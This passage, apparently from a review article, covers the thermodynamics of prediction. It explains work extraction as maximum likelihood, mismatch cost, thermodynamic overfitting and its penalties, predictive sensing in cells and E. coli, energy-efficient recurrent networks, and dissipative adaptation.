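Some of the cost cannot be removed by either method. Elliott and colleagues describe a strategy with two memory states, A and B, and two possible inputs. On input 1, an agent in A answers 0 and moves to B, while an agent in B answers 1 and moves to A. On input 0, the agent answers 0 and goes to A from either state. The agent has to keep A and B perfectly distinct in case the next input is 1, so their quantum versions cannot overlap, and it has no random choices to make in advance. If the next input is 0, the distinction is useless and the agent has to discard it. When a fair coin sets the inputs, this happens on half of all steps, and the average cost is 0.46 kT ln 2 per step.

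## Learning a predictive model from limited data

The devices described so far had the right probabilities built in. The ratchet on the Even Process, for example, had the correct causal states and the correct probabilities in each. A device in an unfamiliar environment has to estimate both from the data it has received, and its estimates will be partly wrong. These errors waste work, and for an efficient engine the amount wasted follows directly from the probabilities it assigned to the data.

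### Work as a measure of fit

Suppose that each cell of a tape holds a 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An engine built for these odds can draw work from a cell in two steps:

1. It suddenly lowers the energy of state 1 by kT ln 1.8 and raises the energy of state 0 by kT ln 5. A cell that holds a 1 yields 0.588 kT, and a cell that holds a 0 takes 1.609 kT.
2. It slowly brings the two states back to the same level. The cell ends up random, and on average this step neither yields nor takes work.

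The average gain is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 kT, which is all the free energy in the cell. The sizes of the two shifts are, in effect, the engine's model of the tape. An engine built for some other probability q of a 1 gains kT ln(2q) from a 1 and kT ln(2(1 − q)) from a 0. In both cases, the gain is kT ln 2 plus kT times the natural logarithm of the model's probability for that symbol.

Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020), in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production*, proved that the same rule holds for patterned sequences. Their engine stores its model's causal state and uses it to set the energies for the next cell. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply, so their logarithms add up:

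$$W = kT\ln P_\theta(y_1 \ldots y_L) + kT\,L\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$$

Here P_θ, the model's likelihood, is the probability that model θ gives to the whole sequence of L symbols, and |𝒴| is the number of different symbols. The last term is the same for every model, so the engine that gains the most work from a given sequence is the one whose model gives that sequence the highest probability. Choosing a model this way is called maximum-likelihood estimation, a standard method in statistics and machine learning.

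The equality holds only for engines that waste nothing when their model is correct and that leave every cell random, with its energy levels returned to their initial values. The memory begins in a known state and ends in one that depends on the data, which adds another term to the work. *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues, 2024) shows that resetting the memory cancels this term exactly.

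The 2020 paper turns the equality into a learning method by giving each candidate engine its own copy of the data, measuring the work, and keeping the engine that gained the most. The work serves only as a score, because a candidate can gain at most kT ln 2 per binary cell (no probability exceeds 1), and writing a known symbol into a random cell takes at least that much. Something outside the engines also has to compare them and select the best. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that their method is thermodynamic in its objective, unlike physical systems that adapt on their own when an outside force drives them. They cite a study in which a system of that kind learned markedly less well than a machine-learning algorithm.

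### What a wrong model wastes

The table shows how engines built for different probabilities perform on the tape with 90% 1s.

| Model's probability of a 1 | Gain from a 1 | Gain from a 0 | Average gain per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.470 kT | −0.916 kT | 0.331 kT |
| 0.9 | 0.588 kT | −1.609 kT | 0.368 kT |
| 0.99 | 0.683 kT | −3.912 kT | 0.224 kT |
| 0.999 | 0.692 kT | −6.215 kT | 0.001 kT |
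| 1 | 0.693 kT | unlimited loss | unlimited loss |

Overconfidence is the more expensive mistake. The models with 0.8 and 0.99 are about equally far from the true probability, but the second wastes 0.144 kT per symbol and the first only 0.037 kT. An engine that gives 0 no chance at all would have to raise that state infinitely high, so a single 0 would cost it an unlimited amount. (A real device has a highest energy level it can reach, so its loss would be large but finite.)

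The waste is an example of mismatch cost, the extra dissipation when a device tuned to one probability distribution meets another. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert gave the general formula in 2017:

$$W_{\text{mismatch}} = kT\,\big(D[p\|q] - D[p'\|q']\big)$$

p is the actual starting distribution, q is the starting distribution for which the device wastes the least work, and p′ and q′ are the distributions the process turns them into. The engine leaves every cell random whatever it held before, so the second term is zero and the mismatch cost is kT D[p‖q], which is 0.144 kT for the model with 0.99. Erasing a bit with a procedure designed for other odds wasted work for the same reason. A slow NOT operation has no mismatch cost because it doesn't change the divergence between the two distributions.

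Boyd and colleagues show that, for a patterned source, an engine wastes kT times the relative entropy between the source's probabilities for the next symbol and the engine's, per symbol, averaged over the joint states of the source and engine. The same formula covers waste from wrong probabilities and waste from too little memory. For a memoryless engine on the Even Process, it gives a loss of 0.174 kT per symbol, the same as before.

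### Overfitting to a short sample

Suppose the engine's builder doesn't know how common 1s are and has ten symbols to learn from. With a probability of 35%, all ten are 1s. The maximum-likelihood model then gives 1 a probability of 1. This model gains 6.93 kT from the training data, while the correct model averages 3.68 kT from ten cells. However, the maximum-likelihood model fails at the first 0. The second law allows its large gain because the law limits the average over all the sequences the source might have produced.

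A model that fits accidental features of its training data will waste energy on new data from the same source, a problem Boyd and colleagues call thermodynamic overfitting. The risk grows with the number of memory states, because the model must estimate separate probabilities for each state from only part of the data. With enough states, an engine could store the whole training sequence and assign every other sequence a probability of zero.

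To study the effect, they randomly generated a source with two symbols and five causal states, in which every sequence was possible. They trained engines with one, two and three memory states on the first symbol of a 100-symbol sequence, then on the first two, and so on up to all 100. The best odds for each memory state are the fractions of times it received each symbol, so they could use a computer to try every possible pattern of transitions between states and choose the engine that gained the most work from the training data. They then calculated exactly how much work each chosen engine would gain per symbol from an endless supply of new data.

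In training, an engine with more states always gained at least as much work as one with fewer. For training lengths below about 20, the best engines often gained the full kT ln 2 per symbol, which means that their models reproduced the sequence with certainty. On new data, the three-state engine lost an unlimited amount of work until the training length reached about 50, because at least one of its states had never received one of the two symbols in training and so gave that symbol a probability of zero. With about 100 training symbols, the three-state engine outperformed the engines with smaller memories and extracted nearly as much work as any engine could, although the source had five states.

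The lengths of 50 and 100 come from a single training sequence. Boyd and colleagues repeated the exercise with two sequences from the same source and got considerably different results. The mechanism of overfitting is general, but an engine trained on another sequence could need much more or much less data.

### Two penalties for complexity

Machine learning usually deals with overfitting by regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from a model's score during training. Boyd and colleagues propose two penalties that correspond to physical costs.

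One is the energy dissipated in setting up the engine. Its energy levels have to match the model's probabilities, and Boyd and colleagues imagine checking each probability by confining a cell to one symbol and letting it relax. If the model gives symbol y a probability of θ(y|s) in memory state s, this relaxation dissipates −kT ln θ(y|s). To get their penalty, they sum this over all symbols and memory states and multiply the total by an adjustable factor α.

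For a single memory state and two symbols, the best q for a sequence with N₁ ones and N₀ zeros is now the one that maximises

$$N_1\ln q + N_0\ln(1-q) + \alpha\,\big[\ln q + \ln(1-q)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q = \frac{N_1+\alpha}{N_1+N_0+2\alpha}$$

The penalty has the same effect as adding α imaginary sightings of each symbol to the data. With α = 1, the estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, (N₁ + 1)/(N + 2) for N observed symbols. Bayes' theorem gives the same probability for the next symbol if every value of q was equally likely beforehand. No symbol gets a probability of zero, so the loss is finite.

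The table compares the two methods after ten training symbols from the source with 90% 1s.

| 1s in training | Chance of this | Maximum-likelihood q | Its gain on new data | Laplace's q | Its gain on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1 | unlimited loss | 0.917 | 0.366 kT |
| 9 | 39% | 0.9 | 0.368 kT | 0.833 | 0.350 kT |
| 8 | 19% | 0.8 | 0.331 kT | 0.75 | 0.296 kT |
| 7 | 6% | 0.7 | 0.252 kT | 0.667 | 0.218 kT |

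Laplace's rule gives up a few hundredths of kT per symbol in the other three cases to avoid a far larger loss in the first.

The other penalty is for synchronising, which Boyd and colleagues call autocorrection. An engine that starts work in the middle of a sequence doesn't have the right memory state yet. Suppose each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and an engine with two memory states records the last symbol. At the start it has received nothing, so its memory is in a random state. It sets its energy levels for odds of 90 to 10 when the real odds are even, which wastes 0.511 kT on average. From the second symbol on, it is synchronised with the source.

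If symbols repeat with probability 0.6 instead, the same false start wastes only 0.020 kT. Both sources have a statistical complexity of one bit, but the energy wasted in synchronising also depends on how much the memory states differ in their predictions. Boyd and colleagues include this wasted energy in training by averaging the log-likelihood over all possible starting states. A model whose states make sharply different predictions then scores well only if the data strongly support them.

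### How well the penalties work

Boyd and colleagues tested training on the five-state source with no penalty, with each penalty alone, and with both together. They trained three-state engines on 200 different sequences of 50 symbols each. The engines trained without a penalty gained the most work in training but did worst on new data. Those trained with both penalties gained the least work in training but did best on new data. In a further test with training sequences of 4 to 128 symbols, only the method with both penalties benefited from extra memory even after very short training.

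The results were less uniform for two other sources that need only two states, the Even Process and a noisy version of it. A third memory state did not help with either and sometimes reduced the work. On the Even Process, the set-up penalty alone did about as well as both penalties together. On the noisy version, using both penalties came close to the theoretical limit after 128 symbols, while the other methods were still less reliable.

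A single unlimited loss makes an ordinary average unlimited too, so Boyd and colleagues averaged the exponential of the work per symbol, in which such a loss counts as zero. By this measure, the synchronising penalty alone did better than the set-up penalty alone on the five-state source. That ranking is of little use when losses count in full. The synchronising penalty still allows probabilities of zero, so there is always some chance that the training sequence leads to an unlimited loss, and the ordinary average is therefore an unlimited loss. The set-up penalty rules this out.

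The link between work and likelihood comes from physics, given the conditions on the engine, and so does mismatch cost, but starting with every memory state equally likely is a modelling choice. An engine that starts in the wrong memory state does waste work, although it could avoid this with an extra state for "nothing received yet".

The set-up penalty has a weaker physical basis. A cell that someone confines and then releases does dissipate −kT ln θ, but a builder need not do this for every symbol in every state. Raising or lowering the energy levels of an empty device takes no work. Boyd and colleagues introduce the penalty as a proposal and describe α as a parameter "of our choosing". No physical law requires α = 1, and α = ½ gives a different rule that statisticians also use. Laplace's rule therefore follows from a penalty with a physical interpretation, but not from the laws of thermodynamics.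 Boyd and colleagues suggest that the laws of physics jointly create the conditions for predictive intelligence. Their simulations show that the penalties improve learning, but not that physical systems must generally incur them.

### Learning while the engine runs

These engines train once and keep a fixed model from then on. An engine could also apply Laplace's rule afresh after every symbol, starting from even odds. Its memory then consists of its counts of 1s and 0s, and the link between work and likelihood still applies. Multiplying the successive odds gives the probability of a particular sequence:

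$$P = \frac{N_1!\,N_0!}{(N_1+N_0+1)!}$$

For nine 1s and one 0, this is 1/110, whatever their order. The engine gains 10 ln 2 − ln 110 = 2.23 units of kT, after subtracting the work needed to clear its counts at the end. An engine with the best fixed odds would gain 3.68 kT, but nobody could have known those odds until afterwards. Having to learn the odds therefore reduces the gain by 1.45 kT in this case.

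For any sequence of L binary symbols, the work lost to learning the probability is at most kT ln(L + 1), which is about 2.4 kT for ten symbols and 6.9 kT for a thousand. A thousand symbols from the 90% source yield about 368 kT, so the loss from learning a single probability is relatively small in the long run. An engine with several memory states loses a similar amount in learning the odds for each state, which is one reason a large model needs a long run to be worthwhile.

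The penalty for not knowing the odds in advance also appears in Szilard's engine with many particles. *Optimal Work Extraction and the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Touzo, Marsili and colleagues, 2020) considers an operator who inserts fixed walls into the box, counts the particles in each part, and then releases the walls, which move until the pressures are equal. Each part's share of the box then equals its share of the particles. These shares are the maximum-likelihood estimates of the probabilities of finding a particle in each part, so the final positions of the walls give the estimates.

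The operator may also spend work on arranging the particles before inserting the walls. With the best arrangement, the net work per cycle is kT times the minimax redundancy, a quantity from the theory of data compression. This is the smallest worst-case shortfall that any method can achieve against odds chosen in hindsight. For ten particles and two parts, it is 1.54 nats, whereas the shortfall under Laplace's rule can reach 2.40. The minimax redundancy is a gain for the operator, who can adjust the walls after the data arrive, but a loss for an engine that has to set its odds beforehand.

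Touzo and colleagues note that, for a large number of particles, the net work approaches half of kT times the entropy of the counts. Clearing a record of those counts at the same temperature takes work of at least kT times their entropy, about twice the net work the engine gained by using the record.

### What a record costs and what it is later worth

A learner can also take in a lot of information about its training data without getting better at later tasks. In *Thermodynamics of Learning*, Sudo (2026) separates the information that a memory gains about its training data, and the entropy produced in gaining it, from the memory's value. The value is the extra work that a device can extract from future tasks by reading the memory, compared with a device that cannot read it but can otherwise use the best possible procedure on the same tasks with the same energy budget.

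For any n, Sudo constructs a device whose memory gains n bits of information about both its training data and the outside world, but whose value does not rise. An example is a memory that stores n coin tosses on which no future task depends. Under certain conditions, the value gained is at most kT times the sum of the information gained and the entropy produced, in nats. But Sudo also finds that a device can convert its record into value efficiently and then lose that value when the tasks change, or convert it inefficiently and keep it, so waste during learning is not a reliable sign of overfitting.

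These results deserve some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026 that takes its framework from a companion manuscript, and its theorems concern specially constructed devices. Sudo states that the paper is not a theory of statistical generalisation, the ability to do well on new data from the same source. Its procedures are designed with the correct probabilities, so it does not cover estimating them from a sample, which is where thermodynamic overfitting arises.

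Another preprint, by Kobayashi and Dechant (2026), *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, does deal with estimation from samples. It gives an upper limit on how quickly a neural network's parameters can gain information about the source of its training data. The limit depends on how strongly the average training step responds to the source and on how noisy the steps are. It does not give a minimum heat for learning.

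## Evidence from cells and neural networks

If holding information that does not predict wastes energy, then systems short of energy should tend to become predictive, and systems that predict well should tend to use little energy. Researchers have looked for these tendencies in models of cells, in artificial neural networks and in driven matter, nearly always by calculation or simulation. None of the studies below measured both the heat that a working cell or network releases and the information it holds, and some count protein molecules or neural activity instead of heat.

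### When a slower receptor predicts better

Cells often have to prepare for conditions that do not exist yet, because making an enzyme or changing direction takes time. Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2013), in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing*, calculated how much heat a very simple sensor releases when it is tuned to forecast. Their model has three parts:

1. Signal molecules enter a small volume at a rate that rises and falls as a sine wave with period T. They leave quickly, so their number follows the wave.
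2. The molecules bind to receptors and drop off again at a rate μ.
3. The number of occupied receptors is the sensor's output. Its predictive information is the mutual information between this number and the supply of signal molecules a time τ later.

The quantity to tune is μ, which sets how quickly the receptors respond. It matters only relative to the wave's angular frequency ω = 2π/T. If there are many receptors and few of them are occupied, the heat released per cycle is

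$$\frac{Q}{kT} = 2\pi\nu_0\left(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)\frac{\mu/\omega}{1+(\mu/\omega)^2}$$

Here ν₀ is the average number of occupied receptors and ρ is the size of the swing in supply relative to its mean. Very fast receptors stay close to equilibrium and very slow ones hardly respond, so neither releases much heat. The heat released is greatest at μ = ω. With ten occupied receptors on average and a swing of 50%, it is 4.2 kT per cycle at this maximum, compared with 0.8 kT at μ = 10ω.

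For weak signals, and with r standing for μ/ω, the predictive information in nats is

$$I = \nu_0\left(\frac{\rho\,r}{2}\right)^2\frac{(r\cos\omega\tau-\sin\omega\tau)^2}{(1+r^2)^2}$$

The table shows which speed maximises this for different forecasts. The last two columns are percentages of the information a very fast receptor holds about the present supply.

| Forecast | Best μ/ω | Heat, as share of maximum | Information, best receptor | Information, very fast receptor |
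|---|---|---|---|---|
| T/8 | very fast | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| T/5 | 0.73 | 95% | 12% | 10% |
| T/4 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 0 |
| 3T/8 | 2.4 | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| T/2 | very fast | 0 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.196 of a period, the best strategy switches abruptly from a very fast receptor that releases no heat to a slow one that releases 94% of the maximum.

The slow receptor predicts better because it lags, so its state reflects an earlier value of the supply. Suppose the supply is at its mean and the forecast is for a quarter of a period ahead. The supply will then be at its peak if it is rising now and at its trough if it is falling, but its present value does not show which. Its value a quarter of a period ago does, because half a period after any value, the supply is equally far on the other side of its mean. A receptor with that lag can therefore distinguish the two cases.

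Becker and colleagues say that long-term prediction is best at maximum dissipation. Their weak-signal formula gives exactly this result only for forecasts a quarter of a period ahead. For a stronger signal, they found numerically that the best speed was also close to ω for forecasts three eighths of a period ahead.

The result is consistent with the 2012 bound, which concerns the signal's next value. The receptors satisfy that bound, and for weak signals their non-predictive information accounts for μ²/(μ² + ω²) of the heat, or half at μ = ω. But minimising the waste in this model would lead to a very fast receptor, which is a poor choice for some longer forecasts. Whatever varies the signal does the work, so the heat does not use up the cell's fuel.

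The effect occurs only when the signal tends to oscillate. In simulations, Becker and colleagues replaced the sine wave with a signal that jumped between two levels. Lagging receptors still predicted best if the times between jumps varied by no more than about 58% of their mean. They had no advantage when a jump was equally likely at every moment. That signal is memoryless, meaning that once its present value is known, its past doesn't help predict its future. For any memoryless signal, an instantaneous sensor could in principle release no heat and predict as well as any lagging one.

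Becker and colleagues suggest two cases in which cells may use a lag. In sea urchin sperm, which swim in helices towards an egg, the signal oscillates about once a second, the receptors switch off at a rate of about 0.5ω, and the motor responds after 0.4 of a period. They propose that this lag is optimal for predicting the signal 0.4 of a period ahead. Their own formula does not support this for weak signals, since it gives such a receptor only 16% on the table's scale, against 65% for a very fast one. Both this example and the other, a clock protein in cyanobacteria, rest on published reaction rates, not on measurements of prediction or heat.

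A more elaborate network may not need the lag. In *Optimal Prediction by Cellular Signaling Networks* (2015), Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde looked for the best possible response to noisy signals, but did not calculate heat. They found that a network with several layers can respond to a signal's rate of change as well as its value. When there is little noise, this lets the network predict an oscillating signal quickly even if the present value alone is uninformative. The best multilayer response improved on the best single-layer one by up to 400%. Maximum dissipation is therefore a feature of the best simple receptor and can't be assumed to be a general requirement for long-range prediction.

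The 2015 paper also gives a reason for responding slowly that is unrelated to energy. Random binding makes each reading of a signal unreliable, and a slow response averages out the errors. For a memoryless signal whose correlation with its past values decays at a rate of one per second, the best response rate falls from about 14 per second at a noise level of 0.1 (in the paper's units) to 1.7 per second at a noise level of 1.

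### The price of fresh information

A real cell has to build its sensors and, in many cases, run them on fuel. Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, calculated how a cell should use a limited supply of both. They considered a push-pull network, a common circuit in which occupied receptors switch on "readout" proteins by attaching phosphate and other reactions switch them off again. A readout protein stays on for a time τ_r, so the number that are on reflects the receptors' average state over roughly that time. The cost is

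$$C = \lambda(R+X) + c_1\frac{X\,\Delta\mu}{\tau_r}$$

where R and X are the numbers of receptor and readout proteins. The first term is the cost of making them, which the cell has to do at least at its growth rate λ. The second is the chemical power needed to keep switching the readouts, where Δμ is the free energy used per round and c₁ sets how much power matters relative to proteins. In most of their calculations, Tjalma and colleagues set c₁ to zero, so "cost" means a number of protein molecules, not heat.

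The concentration outside the cell varies randomly by about 10% around its mean. The variation is memoryless, with correlation time τ_ℓ, and the cell has to predict the concentration one correlation time ahead. This is hard because even perfect knowledge of the present concentration would give only 0.105 bits about the later one.

The information bottleneck sets the most predictive information that a network can have for a given amount of information about the past. With a memoryless signal, a network reaches this limit by copying the present value and keeping nothing older, and a push-pull network comes arbitrarily close to doing this if τ_r is short enough. Yet the networks with the most predictive information for their cost are not at the limit. Tjalma and colleagues explain why by counting independent readings. The number available is at most the smaller of

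$$X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R\left(1+\frac{\tau_r}{\tau_c}\right)$$

where τ_c is how long a signal molecule typically affects a receptor's state. Suppose the cell can afford 10,000 proteins:

- With no averaging, it does best to make 5,000 of each kind, which allows 5,000 readings.
- If τ_r is eight times τ_c, each receptor can supply nine independent readings. The cell can then make 1,000 receptors and 9,000 readouts, which allows 9,000 readings.

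The second network gets more information from the same number of proteins, but some of it is older and so less predictive. The best averaging time balances the two effects.

How far this leaves a network from the limit follows from the model's equations. If binding is fast, a network that averages over τ_r has a share of about

$$\frac{\tau_\ell}{\tau_\ell+\tau_r}$$

of the predictive information that the limit allows for the same information about the past. Averaging over a tenth of the signal's correlation time gives 91%. Tjalma and colleagues find that the best networks are close to the limit but below it, and that they approach it as the protein budget grows. Networks designed to hold as much information as possible about the past fall far below it.

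The case for averaging is stronger when power consumption is included. The readouts have to switch faster as τ_r gets shorter, so reaching the limit would take infinite power. An efficient cell therefore keeps some stale information to save power.

### How a bacterium follows a gradient

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by swimming in straight runs separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, it tumbles less and so keeps going. Becker and colleagues (2015) simulated this using the bacterium's measured response and versions three times as fast and half as fast. How quickly the simulated bacteria moved up the concentration gradient was closely related to the information they held about the coming *change* in concentration, but poorly related to the information they held about the concentration itself.

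Tjalma and colleagues applied their theory to this system. An *E. coli* receptor compares the present concentration with an average over the recent past, stored in methyl groups attached to the receptor. The difference shows whether the concentration has been rising. A short methylation time τ_m keeps the comparison up to date but makes the signal small, because the receptor adapts before the concentration has changed much. The random switching of the readout proteins then obscures the signal. A longer τ_m makes the signal stronger but less up to date.

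The optimum here is far from the bottleneck limit. In the model, the receptor's activity is in effect an average of the rate of change over τ_m, so the formula for the push-pull network applies again. The rate of change persists for about 0.9 seconds, roughly the length of a run, and the measured methylation time is about 10 seconds. The bacterium therefore has about 0.9/10.9, or 8%, of the predictive information that the limit allows given how much information it has about the past. Including the readout's averaging time of 0.1 seconds lowers this to about 7%.

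Even so, Tjalma and colleagues find that these settings are close to the best possible with 10,000 proteins in shallow gradients, where the concentration takes at least 5 millimetres to rise by a factor of 2.7. In steeper gradients, the signal is stronger and a shorter methylation time would be better. The real bacterium in these gradients holds more information about the past than the ideal one but less about the future.

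They conclude that evolution has tuned *E. coli* to predict in shallow gradients. This is plausible, but the evidence is a match between a few measured parameters and a model's optimum. They do not know what signals the bacterium meets in nature, and they note that the best design for finding food may not be the one that predicts best. Marzen and Crutchfield raise another difficulty for such arguments: if adaptation improves a sensor's parameters only locally, the sensor can end up with settings that "remember" a past environment.

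A rough estimate also suggests that the thermodynamic penalty for non-predictive information is too small to matter to such a cell. If half of its 5,000 readout proteins are on at any time and the averaging time is 0.1 seconds, the proteins switch off about 12,500 times per second in total. Switching a protein back on uses one molecule of ATP, so at 20 kT per molecule the network uses 250,000 kT per second. Losing ten nats of information about the signal every second would require it to waste only 10 kT per second.

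Cells benefit from using this fuel because a sensor in equilibrium cannot be more precise than its number of receptors allows, whatever circuit it has downstream. Govern and ten Wolde (2014), in *Energy Dissipation and Noise Correlations in Biochemical Sensing*, calculated that a push-pull network must dissipate at least 1 kT per receptor to exceed this limit. In these models, scarcity of proteins and fuel makes a cell selective about what it stores, but the most resource-efficient design can still keep a lot of information that does not predict. A cell with more fuel and protein can predict better.

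### Recurrent networks with an energy penalty

Neuroscientists independently connected prediction with saving energy. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, so it mostly passes on what it failed to predict. Researchers built this arrangement into earlier computer models by hand. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) asked whether it would develop on its own in a network trained only to save energy.

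Their main network had 784 units, one for each pixel of a small image. They showed it sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order, starting anywhere and going from nine back to zero. At each step:

1. Each unit received a recurrent input p, a weighted sum of all the units' previous outputs.
2. The brightness x of the unit's own pixel was added to this, which gave the "preactivation" a = p + x.
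3. The unit's output was a if a was positive, and zero otherwise.

Training could change only the weights in step 1. It minimised the energy proxy, which was the average absolute value of *a* over all units and steps.

Ali and colleagues compared networks using a separate measure, based one third on the units' activity and two thirds on synaptic transmission, which is activity multiplied by the size of the connection weights. These proportions reflect estimates for the mammalian cortex, where sending signals across synapses takes more energy than firing.

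The trained networks learned to cancel the next digit before it arrived, and their predictions became sharper as a sequence went on. Ali and colleagues then looked for specialised units in ten separately trained networks. On average, each network had 16.7 "prediction units", whose preactivation was consistently away from zero for at least one digit, and about 552 "error units", which responded differently when a digit appeared out of order. Prediction units tended to form at the edges of the image, where the pixels were nearly always black.

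With the prediction units switched off, the network could make only one blurred prediction, which resembled the median of all the digits, and its energy use no longer fell as the sequence continued. Switching off the same number of other units had little effect, so the prediction units carried the information about the network's place in the sequence.

The team repeated the experiment with small colour photographs and networks of 3,072 units. The lesions had similar effects, but the specialised groups were much smaller, with an average of 1.8 prediction units and 179 error units. The number of error units varied widely between networks.

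This is weaker evidence for a link between energy and prediction than the paper's title suggests. The preactivation is zero when the recurrent input p equals −x, so the network can minimise it only by predicting the pixel and subtracting it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little to no difference" between minimising their energy function and predicting the input, but they reply that nothing in the training target required separate prediction and error units. That is fair, and the paper's real finding is that these separate units emerged, since prediction itself followed almost directly from using preactivation as the proxy for energy.

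In one control experiment, Ali and colleagues also trained networks to minimise their output and the size of their weights, which is arguably a more direct way to save energy on firing and synapses. These networks could compete with the others on total energy, but they did so through broad inhibition, without sharp predictions. In this setting, then, a network could save energy without becoming a good predictor.

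The proxy is also quite different from heat in the thermodynamic sense:

- It has no temperature, entropy or free energy in it, so there is no way to convert it into kT.
- It depends on the sum of a unit's inputs. Large inputs that cancel give a preactivation of zero, although a brain would use energy to send each of them. (The paper shows that noise discourages this solution.)
- It leaves out other costs, such as maintaining long connections.
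- The computer running the simulation carries out the same multiplications whether the preactivations are large or small, so the training did not make the actual machine use less energy.

In both the experiment and the 2012 theory, saving energy favors prediction only because something else forces the system to respond to its input. A particle that does not respond to its signal wastes no work, and a network that did not respond to its input would have had no energy use to reduce. Ali and colleagues prevented this in their network by fixing the connections from the pixels.

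*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) extended the experiment to moving eyes. Kietzmann had also worked on the 2022 study. The new network received a series of patches from a natural scene, together with a signal describing each coming eye movement, and learned to suppress the patch that the eye was about to land on. To do so, it converted eye positions into positions within the image. The approach can therefore produce a fairly sophisticated internal map, but the study doesn't independently test the link with energy, because the network again minimised preactivation.

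Energy use alone may not determine which information is worth remembering. The preprint *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) compares imaginary agents that learn from eight examples, each containing one useful bit and one irrelevant bit. An agent that stores the useful bit and an agent that stores the irrelevant one both dissipate 16 kT ln 2. These amounts come from assumed numbers of erasures, not from a physical model. But Landauer's bound is the same whatever a memory is about, so some other requirement has to favour the useful bit.

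Efficient prediction also depends on the environment's statistics staying the same. The review *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* (2022) treats predictive coding as a direct consequence of coding sequences efficiently, but notes that a code efficient for one set of statistics is inefficient for others. A brain would therefore have to keep adapting its code as the statistics change, and the theory of efficient coding often leaves out how the brain learns them.

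### Dissipative adaptation

These models all start with a cell or network that already exists. Research on how organised structures form seems to conflict with the 2012 result, which favours systems that dissipate less. Under dissipative adaptation, an idea developed by Jeremy England and others, matter that an outside source keeps driving tends to settle into arrangements that have absorbed and dissipated a lot of work. The second law would then favour structures that dissipate more.

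Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, tries to reconcile the two. The paper is a conceptual argument and contains no simulation or data. It starts from a formula that Nikolay Perunov, Robert Marsland and England published in 2016, which compares how likely a driven system is to go from state 1 to state 2 or to state 3 in a given time:

$$\frac{P(1\to2)}{P(1\to3)} = e^{-(E_2-E_3)/kT}\times\frac{P^*(2\to1)}{P^*(3\to1)}\times\frac{\langle e^{-W/kT}\rangle_{1\to3}}{\langle e^{-W/kT}\rangle_{1\to2}}$$

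The first factor favours low-energy states, as in equilibrium. The second compares the probabilities of the reverse transitions when the driving runs backwards, and so reflects how accessible each state is. The last contains the work W dissipated on the way to each state. If the first two factors equal 1 and the system always dissipates 5 kT in reaching state 2 but 2 kT in reaching state 3, state 2 is e³, or about 20, times as likely as state 3.

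Because of the exponential, reliable dissipation matters more than a high average. Suppose that half the paths to state 2 dissipate 10 kT and the other half dissipate nothing, while every path to state 3 dissipates 1 kT. State 2 has the higher average, 5 kT, but state 3 is about 1.4 times as likely if the other factors are equal. The formula also doesn't imply that matter always evolves towards more dissipation, because the first two factors can outweigh the third.

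Ueltzhöffer's argument goes on in three steps.

First, a structure that is out of equilibrium needs a minimum supply of work to stay that way. This minimum power is kT times the rate at which its relative entropy to equilibrium would start to fall if the supply stopped. For instance, take a bead in a symmetric double well that leaves each well about once every 10 seconds. Keeping it in the left well 90% of the time requires at least

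$$kT \times 0.1 \times (0.9-0.1)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = 0.176\,kT \text{ per second.}$$

Second, the structure has to get this work from the energy flow that sustains it. If it can extract at most 1 kT per step and needs 0.8 kT to maintain itself, it can waste at most 0.2 kT. By the 2012 bound, it can therefore hold no more than 0.2 nats of non-predictive information at each step. The structure must be efficient to survive, but it still opens a route for energy to dissipate that would otherwise be closed. The second law can therefore favour an efficient structure over no structure at all, which is how Ueltzhöffer resolves the apparent contradiction.

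Third, structures draw energy from other structures. The sun dissipates nuclear energy, and life on Earth uses the difference between sunlight and the cold night sky. According to Ueltzhöffer, each level has a smaller difference to use, but the work needed to maintain a structure may not shrink. There would therefore be less room for waste towards the top of the hierarchy, where nervous systems appear.

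The first two steps are sound, but a narrow margin limits only non-predictive information, and a structure with no memory also meets that limit. The argument needs an energy source whose supply varies in a way that a structure can exploit only by predicting it. The 2012 bound also assumes that the system does not influence its signal, but a structure that drains its energy source usually does.

The third step has the least support, because the paper gives no figures for how the margin changes from level to level. The estimate for *E. coli* suggests that at least some organisms are far from the limit, since one of its signalling networks alone may use thousands of times more energy than the bound on non-predictive information requires.

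Ueltzhöffer proposes testing the idea in a simulation. Its energy source would need to be hard to tap, but easier for a structure that anticipates how the source changes. The system would need enough possible states for complicated structures to form, and the source would have to yield at most slightly more energy than such a structure needs to maintain itself. If the argument is right, predictive structures should then appear without anyone designing them. He cites earlier simulations in which driven systems organised themselves into states that depended on how they had dissipated energy in the past, but those studies do not show that the structures predicted anything.

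## Whether energy costs favour a lean world model in an embedded reasoner

Ueltzhöffer's argument is about structures that might form without a designer. A related argument starts from an embedded reasoner, which is a physical part of the world it models and has finite memory and energy. Its world model consists of the internal states by which it represents its surroundings and anticipates them. The argument concludes that physics favours a lean world model, one that keeps what helps to predict and little else:

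1. A part of the world has fewer distinguishable states than the whole, so the reasoner can't hold a complete record of the world.
2. A finite memory in steady use must eventually overwrite what it holds.
3. Overwriting takes work, and correlations that go stale waste work.
4. The reasoner needs some memory to do its job, and its energy is limited.
5. It should therefore keep the information that predicts and discard the rest.

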